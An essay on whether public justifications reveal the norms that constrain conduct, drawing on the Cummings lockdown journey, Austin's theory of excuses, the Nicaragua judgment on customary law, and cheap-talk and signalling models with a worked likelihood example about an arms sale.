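# Whether public justifications reveal the norms that constrain conduct

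## Norms, reasons given in public, and the question between them

A public justification is a reason that someone states openly to show that their conduct was permitted or right. Governments justify military strikes to other governments, companies justify price rises to regulators, and AI developers justify the release of a new model to customers and officials. Some of the listeners, called a sanctioning audience, can usually punish the speaker, for example with a fine, a lost vote or a cancelled contract. Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists have long disagreed about what an outsider can learn from such a justification. It may show which norms (standards by which a group judges conduct right or wrong) constrain the speaker, or only which words the speaker thought were safe to use.

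### A drive to County Durham

On 25 May 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, held a press conference in the garden of 10 Downing Street amid calls for his resignation. Two months earlier, in the first days of the national lockdown against Covid-19, he had driven his wife and four-year-old son 260 miles to County Durham, according to BBC News' *Dominic Cummings*. Regulations then in force in England prohibited people from leaving home without a "reasonable excuse". The government had gone further in its guidance, telling people to remain in their primary residence.

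Cummings defended his trip without attacking the regulations or the guidance. In his statement, which the *Spectator* magazine printed as *Dominic Cummings: Why I travelled to Durham*, he argued that the rules on small children in extreme circumstances had left him room for judgement. His wife had fallen ill, he thought he had probably caught the virus himself, and his nieces, aged 17 and 20, had offered to look after the couple's son on the family farm if both parents became too sick. He told reporters that he did not believe he had broken the rules.

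It is still unclear whether the exception covered Cummings. Full Fact's *What did the lockdown rules say when Dominic Cummings travelled to Durham?* (2020) compared his account with the official texts. Public Health England, which issued the self-isolation guidance, had accepted that households with children might not manage every measure, but this caveat seemed to apply to a whole page of advice, including cleaning surfaces, and did not single out the instruction to stay at home. Jenny Harries, the deputy chief medical officer, had described a small child whose carers could not cope as "an exceptional circumstance", but she was answering a question about parents who were already too ill, and Cummings feared only that he and his wife might become so. The law was looser than the guidance because its list of reasonable excuses was not exhaustive. Only a court could have decided whether his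 excuse was good enough, so the breach remains an allegation.

Cummings named three considerations in his decision to make the journey: care for the child, the chance of returning to work if the government began testing its advisers, and threats from people who had come to his London house. Only childcare matches the exception he relied on. If he would have gone north because of the threats alone, the exception might still have been open to him, but it would not have been why he went. A stated reason that the actor did not act on is a pretext, and the transcript is not enough to prove or rule out a pretext here.

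Which rule his audience was enforcing is a separate question. The police and the courts could issue penalties under the regulations, but the reporters in the garden held him to a simpler, stricter rule. Laura Kuenssberg, then the BBC's political editor, suggested that he was using a "loophole" and asked whether he understood why people saw one version of the rules for him and another for everyone else. In BBC News' *Coronavirus* she wrote that he had at the very least broken the spirit of the rules. Robert Peston, another political journalist, relayed a fear among the government's own scientific advisers that personal discretion would put lives at risk. That afternoon he faced the possible loss of his job, and judging by those questions, whether he kept it depended more on a norm of equal sacrifice than on the wording of the regulations.

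We can also ask which rule Cummings himself accepted. An actor accepts a norm when it treats the norm as a reason to act and as a standard for criticising itself and others. A norm is enforced when an audience will punish a breach, whether or not the actor accepts it. Many norms are both accepted and enforced. Cummings said that he had argued for the lockdown, that he knew how much the British people hated unfairness, and that those who helped to make the rules should answer for their actions. He would have said all of this whether he accepted those norms or only wanted to keep his post. His judgement of a junior colleague who had made the same drive would be better evidence.

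### Conformity and compliance

Where a norm exists, someone who departs from it can expect a demand for reasons. A regularity is only a pattern in what people do. Most households in a street may draw their curtains at dusk, but a family that leaves them open does not have to explain itself to the neighbours. Scott and Lyman (1968) made the demand for reasons the centre of their theory in *Accounts*. They observed that people do not ask for an account of routine conduct: in the United States of their day, nobody asked a married couple why they kept a home and raised children, and anyone who did would have seemed to be joking or unwell.

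Conformity is behaviour that matches a norm for any reason, while compliance is behaviour that matches a norm because of that norm. A man whose broken leg kept him in bed in April 2020 conformed to the stay-at-home rule without complying with it. His neighbour, who wanted to visit her parents but stayed home because the rule forbade the trip, complied. This was compliance even if she did not accept the rule and only feared a fine. Some writers hold that a norm binds fully only once people have internalised it and follow it for its own sake, even unobserved, but compliance as defined here does not require that.

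The two houses look the same from the street. Departures from the rule are also hard to interpret, because a family loading its car may reject the lockdown, may never have heard of the rule, or may believe that an exception applies.

### Justifications, excuses and other answers

The standard distinction between justifications and excuses comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). A person accused of doing something bad, wrong or inept can justify the act by accepting responsibility for it and arguing that it was good, sensible or at least permissible in the circumstances. Or the person can offer an excuse, which admits that the act was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none, on the grounds that he slipped, was pushed or was really doing something else.

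In Austin's example, someone who drops a tea-tray can justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp." His footnote on blame explains the difference. Blaming someone for breaking a vase may mean disapproving of the breaking, which a justification would answer. It may also mean holding that person responsible for a breakage that everyone already regrets, and an excuse would answer that.

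Excuses and justifications are not always easy to tell apart. Someone who pleads provocation may mean that rage overwhelmed him, which is an excuse, or that the injury entitled him to hit back, which is a justification. Austin thought that speakers were often unsure which they meant. Baron acknowledges in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers still argue over where the difference lies. She also separates both defences from diplomatic immunity, which protects a person without clearing them of blame. An envoy who claims immunity makes no claim about whether the conduct was right.

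Scott and Lyman brought Austin's distinction between excuses and justifications into sociology. They call both "accounts", meaning statements people make to explain unanticipated or untoward behaviour. A soldier who admits killing but holds that the enemy deserved it offers a justification. If he grants that killing is wrong but says he was under orders, he offers an excuse. Scott and Lyman distinguish accounts from plain explanations, which concern events where no misconduct is at issue and nothing in the relationship is at stake. A historian who traces Cummings's journey to exhaustion and fear explains it causally, and the explanation would be just as good if the journey had been lawful or indefensible.

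*Accounting for organizational misconduct* (1992) sorts answers to a charge of wrongdoing by whether the actor admits that the act did net harm and whether the actor admits responsibility. An actor who admits both makes a concession, while one who admits neither may be denying the facts. Researchers on accounts call a flat denial a refusal. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) gives the example of a driver who tells the police officer that the charge is not right.

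Cummings used several of these in one afternoon. He denied that he had gone back to Durham on 19 April and offered photographs and data from his phone as proof. He conceded that he should "arguably" have spoken to the prime minister before leaving, and more plainly that he should have made his statement sooner. He justified the journey itself, and told Kuenssberg that he did not regret it. An excuse, such as that illness and worry had clouded his judgement, would have meant admitting that the drive was wrong.

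Whether a speaker denies, excuses or justifies an act affects what others can learn about the norm. A speaker who denies the facts need not take a position on what the rule permits. One who offers an excuse admits that the act fell short of some standard. A speaker who justifies the act has to state or imply what the standard allows, which commits him to a version of it that others can examine and use against him.

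### Motives as a shared vocabulary

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940) argued that other people take a person's words as an indicator of what that person will do next, and that the words serve to coordinate action. He rejected the idea that language expresses something already present in the individual, so he did not treat a stated reason as a report, accurate or not, from inside the speaker. On his account, motives are the terms in which people interpret conduct, and each kind of situation has its typical stock of them. The sociologist's task is then to explain why people offer and accept certain reasons in a given situation and not others, for "the differing reasons men give for their actions are not themselves without reasons."

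In the Downing Street case, this means asking what Cummings's listeners would count as a reason rather than what he was thinking. In Britain in May 2020, a sick child counted as a reason, but a wish for country air did not.

Field observation gives the idea some support. Poulson and colleagues describe a hunter in Virginia who dragged an untagged dead deer onto the road beside a game wardens' checkpoint. State rules required a tag. The warden told him, in a friendly way, that the first thing he had to remember was to tag his deer. The hunter then explained that he had wanted to get the meat out of the heat and had not thought about the tag until he saw the warden. Poulson and colleagues read the warden's remark as offering an excuse, which the hunter accepted and filled in with details. The warden let him keep the deer and wrote him a citation. Poulson and colleagues also cite research on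 traffic stops in which officers who suggested a justification ("Looks like you're in a hurry to get somewhere important") tended to get one in reply, while officers who only named the offence, or who seemed hostile, tended to get denials. Perhaps the hunter really had forgotten, but the warden, who had the power to punish him, did much to shape the form of his answer.

People can also prepare reasons before the act they are meant to explain. *Anticipatory Accounts* reports interviews with 36 women about how they planned to feed their babies. Thirty intended to breastfeed, and 17 of these already expected that they might give it up and had elaborate reasons ready. The paper presents this as support for a stronger claim by Mills, that having an acceptable vocabulary for doing the wrong thing makes people more likely to do it. But the numbers fit another explanation about as well, that women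 who foresaw difficulty had more cause to prepare an answer.

*Reexamining Mills on Motive* criticizes sociologists for replacing the study of motive with the study of talk about motive, usually on Mills's authority, and criticizes Mills himself for tying vocabularies too closely to social position. The criticism is persuasive here because treating stated motives as moves in a social exchange leaves open what motivated the speaker, and Mills's method does not answer that question.

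### Cheap talk and unreadable conduct

People who think about such cases tend to start from one of two views. The first is that only conduct counts, because a liar can offer a justification as easily as an honest speaker can, so hearing it doesn't help us tell them apart. Cummings explained himself two months after the event, when the press had already found out and his job was at risk, and a man who had left London purely for comfort would have mentioned the child too. Austin himself remarked that people in this position will say "almost anything", because they are flurried or anxious to get off. The sceptic would therefore judge Cummings's motives by what he did, not by his assurances. Households with a suspected case were supposed to plan ahead and ask others to help them stay at home, and, as Full Fact noted, he told a reporter that he had not asked anyone in London. He thought it unreasonable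 to expose a friend to the disease when a niece had already volunteered. On 12 April he also drove for half an hour to the outskirts of Barnard Castle, a nearby town, by his own account to test whether he could drive safely.

On the opposite view, we cannot tell whether conduct obeys or breaches a norm without considering the reasons for it. Under the lockdown regulations, whether a journey was lawful depended on the excuse for it, so nobody could classify Cummings's 260-mile drive without considering one. Austin argued more generally that even a simple action is more than a physical movement, and that people choose among descriptions of it. Someone who says that a killing took place in battle, for example, is objecting to the word "murder". The sceptic's own evidence depends on this too, since Cummings's failure to ask for help in London counts against him only because the guidance told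 people to ask. If he had announced that the lockdown was a mistake and that he would no longer observe it, the same journey would have been a repudiation of the rule, with different consequences for everybody still staying at home.

This second argument shows only that an observer needs *some* reasons to classify an act. Its supporters sometimes want it to prove more, but it does not establish that the actor's own stated reasons are the right ones. The fact-checkers, for example, compared the childcare exception with the official texts without first deciding whether Cummings was sincere.

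Separating the questions resolves much of the disagreement. Sceptics are mostly talking about motive and the norms a person accepts, and there they have good reason to distrust public justifications. The other side is mostly talking about what the act was and which rule applied to it. The two sides do disagree about whether justifications reveal the norms that are enforced. A liar who hopes to escape punishment must pick a lie he expects to work, so if he knows his audience, his choice is evidence of what that audience will tolerate. Sceptics can grant this and still object that he may have misjudged. Scott and Lyman retell a case from the anthropologist Oscar Lewis's study of a Mexican family, in which a husband told his wife that the red marks on his shirt were paint from work. She was furious. She said she understood that no man was satisfied with one woman, but she could not bear being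 made a fool of. The husband had denied the facts to a listener who would have accepted an excuse, and anyone who inferred her standards from his choice of defence would have got them wrong.

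## How a defence of conduct points to a rule

International lawyers have had to work out in detail what a public defence proves, because part of their law is unwritten. No parliament legislates for all states, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Much of the law outside treaties is customary international law, which lawyers identify by looking at what states do and how they explain it. When a government bombs its neighbour and explains why, the explanation may become evidence in a later dispute about when the law allows force.

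### Practice and opinio juris

A custom in international law has two elements, a general practice and opinio juris, or acceptance as law. A practice is general when enough states, from enough parts of the world, act in much the same way. Opinio juris means that states follow the practice because they believe, or claim, that the law requires or permits it. The standard modern account is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies and develops international law. Neither element is enough alone. A legal conviction that nobody acts on is "mere aspiration". States roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is only a usage because no state thinks the law obliges it to do so.

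Opinio juris separates law from habit, but it is hard to observe. Donaghue, in *Normative Habits, Genuine Beliefs and Evolving Law*, takes the problem from the legal theorist Martti Koskenniemi. Observers need to know a state's motive to tell which of its acts have legal meaning, but they cannot see the motive and must infer it from the acts, so the reasoning is circular.

A public statement offers a way out of this circle. Suppose a navy lets foreign ships through a strait. It may do so out of courtesy, fear or a sense of legal duty, and the ships pass in the same way whatever the motive. If the foreign minister tells parliament that the law obliges the government to keep the strait open, observers have evidence of the motive besides the passage of ships.

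The United Nations conclusions list public statements made on behalf of states as evidence of opinio juris. They also list official publications such as military manuals, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, national court decisions, treaty provisions and states' conduct in connection with international resolutions. The clearest evidence is an express statement that customary law permits, prohibits or requires a practice. A casual remark usually carries less weight than a considered one, and a junior official's words may carry less than a minister's. A legal adviser's opinion does not show the state's position if the government declined to follow it. Practice that heavily burdens a state, or goes against its clear interests, is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. By that standard, a defence of disputed conduct is weaker evidence, since it nearly always serves the speaker.

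The commentary describes opinio juris as a belief or conviction, though almost everything on the list of evidence for it is a public act. A court that finds opinio juris has established what position states took openly, but not whether any minister privately agreed with it or whether the government would follow the rule if no one were watching.

### The Nicaragua judgment

In the 1980s the United States supported the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and its agents also acted against the country directly, including by mining its waters. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost in 1984 and took no further part. It had accepted the Court's authority with a reservation that prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter, which bans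 force between states. They therefore had to decide whether the ban also existed as customary law.

State practice alone was weak evidence for a ban on using force or intervening in other states' affairs, because states had kept doing both. Donaghue notes that the International Court of Justice admitted that violations were "not infrequent". In paragraph 186 of its June 1986 judgment, the Court said that practice did not have to be perfect. It was enough that states generally followed the rule and generally treated departures from it as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. The Court then considered a state that appears to break a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions or justifications within that rule. It held that, whether or not the defence is a good one, "the significance of that attitude is to confirm rather than to weaken the rule."

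The American defence fitted this description. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence by helping Nicaragua's neighbours against armed groups that Nicaragua supplied. The Charter itself makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack, and the Court found that the exception also exists in customary law.

The inference runs as follows:

1. A state does something that appears to break a recognised rule.
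2. The state answers that an exception to the rule covers what it did.
3. An exception is needed only where the rule applies. A government that believed all states were free to use force would have no use for a plea of self-defence.
4. By pleading the exception, the state publicly treats the rule as the standard for judging its act.
5. This is evidence that the state accepts the rule as law. The evidence survives if the plea fails, because a bad plea of self-defence relies on the ban as much as a good one does.

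The third step is sound, but the argument as a whole needs several premises that the Court did not spell out. One is that the rule already exists, because a plea can show that states still recognise a ban but cannot create one. The Court drew the ban from other evidence. Both governments agreed that the Charter's principles on force essentially matched customary law, and states had consented to a General Assembly declaration on friendly relations. The judges said that even from this evidence they could deduce opinio juris only "with all due caution".

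The state must also make a legal claim and mean it. A government that calls its raid "measured" has not made a legal claim. Lawyers also often argue in the alternative, saying that there is no such rule but that, if there were, the act would fall within an exception. A state that pleads self-defence in this way concedes the rule only for the sake of argument, so the fourth step fails.

The exception also needs limits. "Force is unlawful except when we find it useful" has the form of a rule with an exception, but it forbids nothing, so a state that pleaded it would not confirm any meaningful rule.

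The last premise is that the state could have answered differently. If every government would plead self-defence whatever it thought of the ban, the plea is no evidence of which governments accept the ban. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner have raised this doubt about customary law in general. Even an insincere plea would still be evidence about the audience, because it would show that governments expect trouble if they bomb a neighbour without offering a legal ground.

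In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that self-defence required an armed attack. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support did not amount to one, although it might be an unlawful threat or use of force or an unlawful intervention. The state under attack also had to declare itself the victim, since another state could not decide this on its behalf. The Court rejected the American plea and found that the United States had violated international law. By the reasoning of paragraph 186, the failed plea still supported the ban on force.

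### Why a breach does not refute a norm

In the same year, the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie reached a similar position while criticising research on international regimes, the arrangements through which states govern matters such as trade, money or the oceans. Their colleagues defined regimes by shared expectations but tried to infer those expectations from behaviour alone. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought this method was unsuited to studying shared expectations. One contrary observation may refute a law of physics, but a norm concerns what people ought to do, so it can be just as valid when people break it. They asked whether drunk driving refutes the law against it, and whether it would if half the population drove drunk. They answered that this depends, among other things, on how the community judges the violation and responds to it.

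To find out whether a norm holds, a researcher needs to know what rationale, plea for understanding or admission of guilt the violator offered, and how others responded to it. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought that behaviour alone was enough to decide this only where non-compliance was widespread, persistent and unexcused.

Kratochwil and Ruggie use the example of France, which took emergency measures against imports after the disturbances of May 1968 and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". It got both from the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that then governed much of world trade, although Kratochwil and Ruggie saw no objective basis for the measures in fact or in the treaty's law. They thought the episode showed the trade regime working, because France treated its restrictions as something its partners had to forgive. Other scholars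 saw it as a sign of cynicism and of fading respect for the trade rules.

The facts fit that reading, but they would also fit if France was too important a market to punish and its partners passed off their weakness as sympathy. Kratochwil and Ruggie granted that power may influence such exchanges and that speakers can manipulate words. They asked researchers to treat verbal evidence as judiciously as any other kind. Researchers could test the two readings by checking how the same partners treated a small country with an equally poor excuse.

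Their argument gives more weight to the audience than the last sentence of paragraph 186 does. Whether everyone accepts or rejects a plea, making it shows that the violator needed one. But if everyone rejects it, other governments know that the exception does not cover that conduct, whereas if everyone accepts it, they may try the same plea themselves.

### Five answers to one accusation

Suppose one state's aircraft cross a border and destroy a factory, and the neighbouring state accuses the attacker of unlawful force before the UN Security Council. The accused government can choose among five answers, as can most accused parties, including an AI developer criticised for releasing a model.

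A state accused of a bombing raid can deny the facts and say that its aircraft never left the ground. Taken literally, this denial does not address the law. The United Nations commentary nonetheless counts it in the rule's favour, on the ground that breaches do less harm to a general practice when the state concerned denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. Presumably a government that thought the bombing lawful would have less reason to hide it. This is modest evidence, since governments also lie to avoid retaliation or to protect their agents. If the lie succeeds and nobody can trace the raid to the attacker, the raid also sets no precedent, because practice contributes to custom only if other states know of it.

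A government offering an exception defence might say that militias using the factory had attacked its towns and that it acted in self-defence. Of the five answers, this one reveals the most about the content of the rule, because the government commits itself to the ban, to self-defence as a limit on the ban, and to the conditions for self-defence. Nicaragua and the United States agreed, despite being on opposite sides of an armed conflict, that a lawful response to an attack must be necessary and proportionate. The government can now expect others to ask when the militias attacked and whether a smaller response would have stopped them. Its neighbour can also use the same argument if militias ever attack across the border in the other direction.

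A reinterpretation defence would start from the wording of the Charter, which forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The government might argue that a raid which takes no land and topples nobody falls outside those words. It would then be accepting a narrower rule than the one its accusers have in mind. The United Nations commentary distinguishes the existence of a rule from its precise content, and this defence supports the existence of the ban while disputing its content.

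A dispute over what a norm prohibits can matter more to the victims than agreement that the norm exists. American officials who defended the "enhanced interrogation" of terrorism suspects after 2001 claimed that their methods were not torture, rather than that torture was acceptable, though many observers disagreed that the methods fell short of torture. The defence suggests that officials still could not openly endorse torture under that name, but it did nothing for the people being interrogated.

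Exceptions and reinterpretations can be hard to tell apart. If the government bombed the factory because it might one day arm an enemy, it would probably plead self-defence, but it would in effect be asking for a wider reading of the exception. The Nicaragua judgment does not settle that claim, because both parties relied only on self-defence against an attack that had already happened, and the International Court of Justice expressly gave no view on responses to an imminent threat.

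Repudiation is easier to interpret. The government announces that the ban on force is no longer in effect and that it doesn't consider itself bound, so its statement is consistent with its bombing. Under the United Nations conclusions, a statement that no such rule exists may cancel the value of conduct that follows the rule as evidence for it. The statement should weigh at least as heavily when the conduct also breaks the rule. But one government cannot abolish a custom by rejecting it, because a custom requires broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, not the agreement of every state. If most other governments condemn the statement and impose sanctions, they are still enforcing the norm that this government has rejected.

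The government can also say nothing, which leaves observers with an act that looks like a breach and no legal defence of it. Donaghue quotes a later passage of the judgment, in which the Court says it has no authority to ascribe to states legal views that they do not advance. A state that bombs without offering a legal justification therefore does not count as confirming the rule, and other states cannot tell which exception, if any, it might have claimed.

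Other states' silence can also count as evidence. Under the United Nations conclusions, a state's failure to react over time may show that it accepts another state's practice as lawful, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state was in a position to react only if it had enough time and ability to respond, and either knew of the practice or could hardly have missed it because it was so public. Circumstances typically call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's own rights or interests.

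The bombed neighbour meets the tests of knowledge and harm, so its silence would have looked like a concession if it had not complained. But it might have kept quiet because it feared a second raid or did not want inspectors asking what the factory made, and the commentary excludes silence for reasons unrelated to legality. Silence from a distant country with no stake in the quarrel is very weak evidence of acceptance.

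### D'Amato's objection

The American law professor Anthony D'Amato made the best-known attack on the Court's method in *Trashing Customary International Law* (1987). He conceded that the Court had always been better at applying custom than at defining it, but thought this had done little harm before Nicaragua because the earlier rulings had stayed close to the norms implicit in what states did. In Nicaragua, he objected, the judges substituted statements for practice. The premise goes back to his 1971 book on custom, from which Donaghue quotes the line "a claim is not an act". On this view, custom has to be made out of conduct, though a claim may put a norm into words.

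D'Amato could point to the American raid on Libya in 1986 and frequent Israeli raids on Palestinian camps in neighbouring countries. He allowed that a narrow core rule might withstand scrutiny, under which force across borders was illegal if it was meant to acquire territory and did so.

Suppose a record lists twenty raids, none of them for territory, each with a plea of self-defence. Someone who looks only at conduct will count twenty pieces of evidence against a broad ban on force, while someone who follows the last sentence of paragraph 186 will count twenty confirmations of it. I would not trust either total. The raids show that the ban failed to stop twenty governments, and the pleas show that all twenty expected somebody to ask for a legal ground. But neither count includes the raids that governments considered and dropped, so neither can show how often the ban fails. According to the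 United Nations commentary, it may be hard to find much practice other than inaction when the rule is a prohibition, and such cases tend to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law.

The claim that words are never practice is the weaker part of the objection. Donaghue counters it with an argument from Michael Akehurst, another scholar of custom, that states often act by speaking. For example, one government may recognise another just by saying so. Akehurst also argued that physical acts do not necessarily give a more consistent picture than statements. Under the United Nations conclusions, too, practice can consist entirely of words, as when governments exchange diplomatic protests.

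Double counting is a more serious problem. If one speech counts as both the practice and the opinio juris, the two-element test is reduced to one element. The International Court of Justice seemed to recognise this danger when it said in paragraph 184 that states' declared recognition of a rule was not enough and that practice had to confirm it. Under the United Nations conclusions, the same document can be evidence of both elements, but each element requires a separate inquiry.

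Donaghue, who defends much of the judgment, thinks the Court went wrong here. He reads paragraph 186 to mean that a state's words outweigh its acts whenever the two conflict, and he cites the international lawyer Hilary Charlesworth, who complained that the Court let the violator's interpretation of its act determine how much the act should count. Governments seldom admit that they have broken the law, so if every defence confirms the rule, nearly every breach will confirm it too, and it is hard to see how a rule could ever lose support.

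That criticism is right about the last sentence of paragraph 186 taken alone, but the earlier sentences partly answer it. They require states to follow the rule in general and to treat departures as breaches. A ban that most states ignored would fail the first requirement, however many of them pleaded self-defence, and a ban whose breaches nobody criticised would probably fail the second.

D'Amato also doubted opinio juris, asking how custom can create law if it depends on a belief that the law already exists. This is a real problem for explaining how a new custom starts. It is less of a problem for the inference in paragraph 186, which begins with a rule that states already recognise.

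### Exceptions that swallow the rule

Even if statements count as evidence of a rule, states may weaken the rule by pleading an exception again and again. The first government to plead self-defence might be answering an attack under way, the next an attack it expects within days, and a third might be bombing a factory that could supply an attacker in ten years' time. By the Court's reasoning, all three pleas confirm the ban on force. But if other governments don't object to any of them, the ban may end up forbidding only raids for which a government can't name any possible threat.

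Norm contestation is open dispute over what a norm requires or whether it should stand. In research on such disputes, Wiener (2007) argued that norms have a dual quality: they structure what people do, and people also construct them through interaction. On this account, norms can be stable for long periods but always remain flexible. If that is right, a dispute about self-defence does not by itself mean that the ban on force is disappearing.

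The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann later made the claim more specific by distinguishing disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. They argue that disputes about application can strengthen a norm because the parties work out what it requires, while widespread disputes about validity tend to weaken it. Exception defences and most reinterpretations concern application, while repudiation concerns validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also judge a norm's robustness partly by whether it guides conduct, so a norm with strong verbal support but no effect on conduct would not count as robust.

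This explains why pleading self-defence is usually less dangerous to the ban than declaring it obsolete. I don't think it removes the worry, though, because nobody disputes the ban's validity in the sequence of three bombings, and the defenders of enhanced interrogation didn't dispute the validity of the torture ban either. In both cases the harm comes from how a dispute about applying the ban is settled.

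The response to a plea is therefore better evidence than the number of pleas. In Nicaragua, the Court rejected the United States' plea and so kept the self-defence exception narrower than the United States wanted. If the judges had accepted that supplying weapons to rebels was an armed attack, any state that armed rebels abroad could lawfully have been met with force, and self-defence would have covered much of the force that the ban was meant to prevent.

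Other governments can reject a plea without a court, by protesting, demanding proof of the attack or cutting off aid. If they sometimes do so, and later governments stop using the version of the plea that failed, the exception still has limits. If the affected states know about the raids and could object but never do, their silence becomes evidence that the wider exception is now the law. In 1968, France's partners gave it the sympathy it asked for. The episode therefore shows that France thought it needed their pardon, but it is little evidence of what they would have refused to forgive.

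## How much weight a stated reason can carry

A government's plea of self-defence can be good evidence for one conclusion and almost worthless for another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Evidence supports the hypothesis when the ratio is above one, supports the rival when it is below one, and supports neither when it equals one.

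The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a child abuse case. The prosecutor points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do this. But if only 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking would be no evidence of abuse, because it is equally common in both groups. Similarly, a plea of self-defence is no evidence of sincerity if every government would make it, whether or not it was sincere.

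An observer who already has an opinion can update it by multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Even odds are 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. Converting odds to a probability this way works only if exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis more likely false than true. For example, a likelihood ratio of about 540 raises a probability of 0.001 to only 0.35.

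Political scientists have begun to use this arithmetic on single events, such as Chile's 2005 tax reform. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend it for showing exactly where two scholars disagree, but warn that any numbers put on such evidence are partly arbitrary. Their suggestions include giving every hypothesis the same prior probability and publishing only the ratios, so that readers can start from their own opinions.

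### Talk that costs nothing

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart 2003) defines cheap talk as plain conversation that binds nobody and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company that has one demanding job and one easy job. If the easy job would bore her when she is able and the demanding job would overwhelm her when she is not, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

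The best-known model of the cases in between is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she wants Rayco to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can't credibly report an exact number, because Rayco would expect her to have inflated it. But she can credibly call her ability "modest" or "strong" if Rayco takes "modest" to mean below 0.3 and "strong" to mean above it. Rayco would then estimate her ability at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. If her true ability is 0.2, she would like Rayco to believe 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so she says "modest". At exactly 0.3, the two words serve her equally well. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would make both words credible, and Rayco would learn nothing from what she said.

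Sobel and Crawford proved that in such a setting the speaker always reveals only a range that contains the truth. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when interests are directly opposed, both sides do no better than if the speaker's message had carried no information.

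An ally can therefore have more reason than a court to trust a government's explanation of a military strike. The government wants the ally to think somewhat better of the strike than the facts warrant, but a badly misinformed ally could ruin their joint plans. It may have no such reason to limit its exaggeration before judges who can order it to pay damages. Aumann and Hart add that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, so a result about one press statement may not hold for months of diplomacy.

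### Signals that cost more to fake

Actions can distinguish between speakers when their words can't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. In one example, half of the applicants would produce 1 unit of value and the rest would produce 2. Education doesn't change what they produce, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5.

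Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and would study. The employer's belief that more educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct, and it would be correct for any threshold between 1 and 2.

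Education works as a signal here because it is harder for one group to get than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, Spence pointed out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not tell the groups apart. Even a very demanding signal therefore proves nothing if an impostor could send it as easily.

For example, a government that exports weapons may face a norm against arming regimes that attack their own civilians. Cancelling a contract would cost any exporter the same revenue, but a government that accepts the norm would lose less overall than one that cares only about the money, because it would also avoid doing something it thinks wrong.

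### Self-interested states and the language of law

Realists in international relations explain states' behavior in terms of power and interest. Their critics thought the amount of legal and moral argument between governments counted against realism, since leaders who cared only about power would not make arguments that nobody would believe. Goldsmith and Posner (2002), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, replied that self-interested states could also have reasons to talk this way.

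Posner and Goldsmith's working paper of the same title (2000) gives two such reasons. Talk can deflect suspicion that a state is politically unstable or hostile to its partners, and it can help states coordinate when they would gain from doing so. Much of this talk is legal and moral because people already use the language of obligation in disputes, and that language is also useful in bargains where nobody cares about morality.

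Suppose that an arms exporter's trading partners expect a stable, friendly government to give a legal explanation for its sales. The explanation takes only a paragraph to write, and a government that offered none would look unstable or hostile, so every government offers one, including the unstable and hostile ones. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. The partners can no longer use the explanations to tell the governments apart, but no single government can stop giving them without arousing suspicion.

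This is a good answer to the critics, because it shows that legal talk could be common even if no state wanted to obey the law. But Posner and Goldsmith go further and write that moral and legal rhetoric results from strategic incentives and not from a desire to comply. The pooling argument can't establish this, because if sincere and self-interested states talk alike, a state's talk isn't evidence of which kind it is.

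According to the law professor Michael Scharf, critics of Goldsmith and Posner's later book, *The Limits of International Law*, made a related complaint that its account of the law's role in its case studies was largely conjectural. Scharf met the ten living former Legal Advisers to the US State Department to find out which legal arguments policymakers had heard and how they had responded. The advisers were better placed to know this than outside scholars because they had given the advice themselves. But their testimony needs some discounting too, since they were lawyers recalling how much their own work had mattered.

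### An arms sale in numbers

Suppose the exporting government sells helicopters to a regime whose forces have fired on protesters. When critics object, the government answers that the norm does not forbid the sale because the helicopters are for border patrol. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds.

| Hypothesis | Evidence | Probability of the evidence if true | Probability of the evidence if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
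|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government accepts the norm | It defends the sale | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 0.53 |
| An audience enforces the norm | It defends the sale | 0.85 | 0.2 | 4.25 | about 0.81 |
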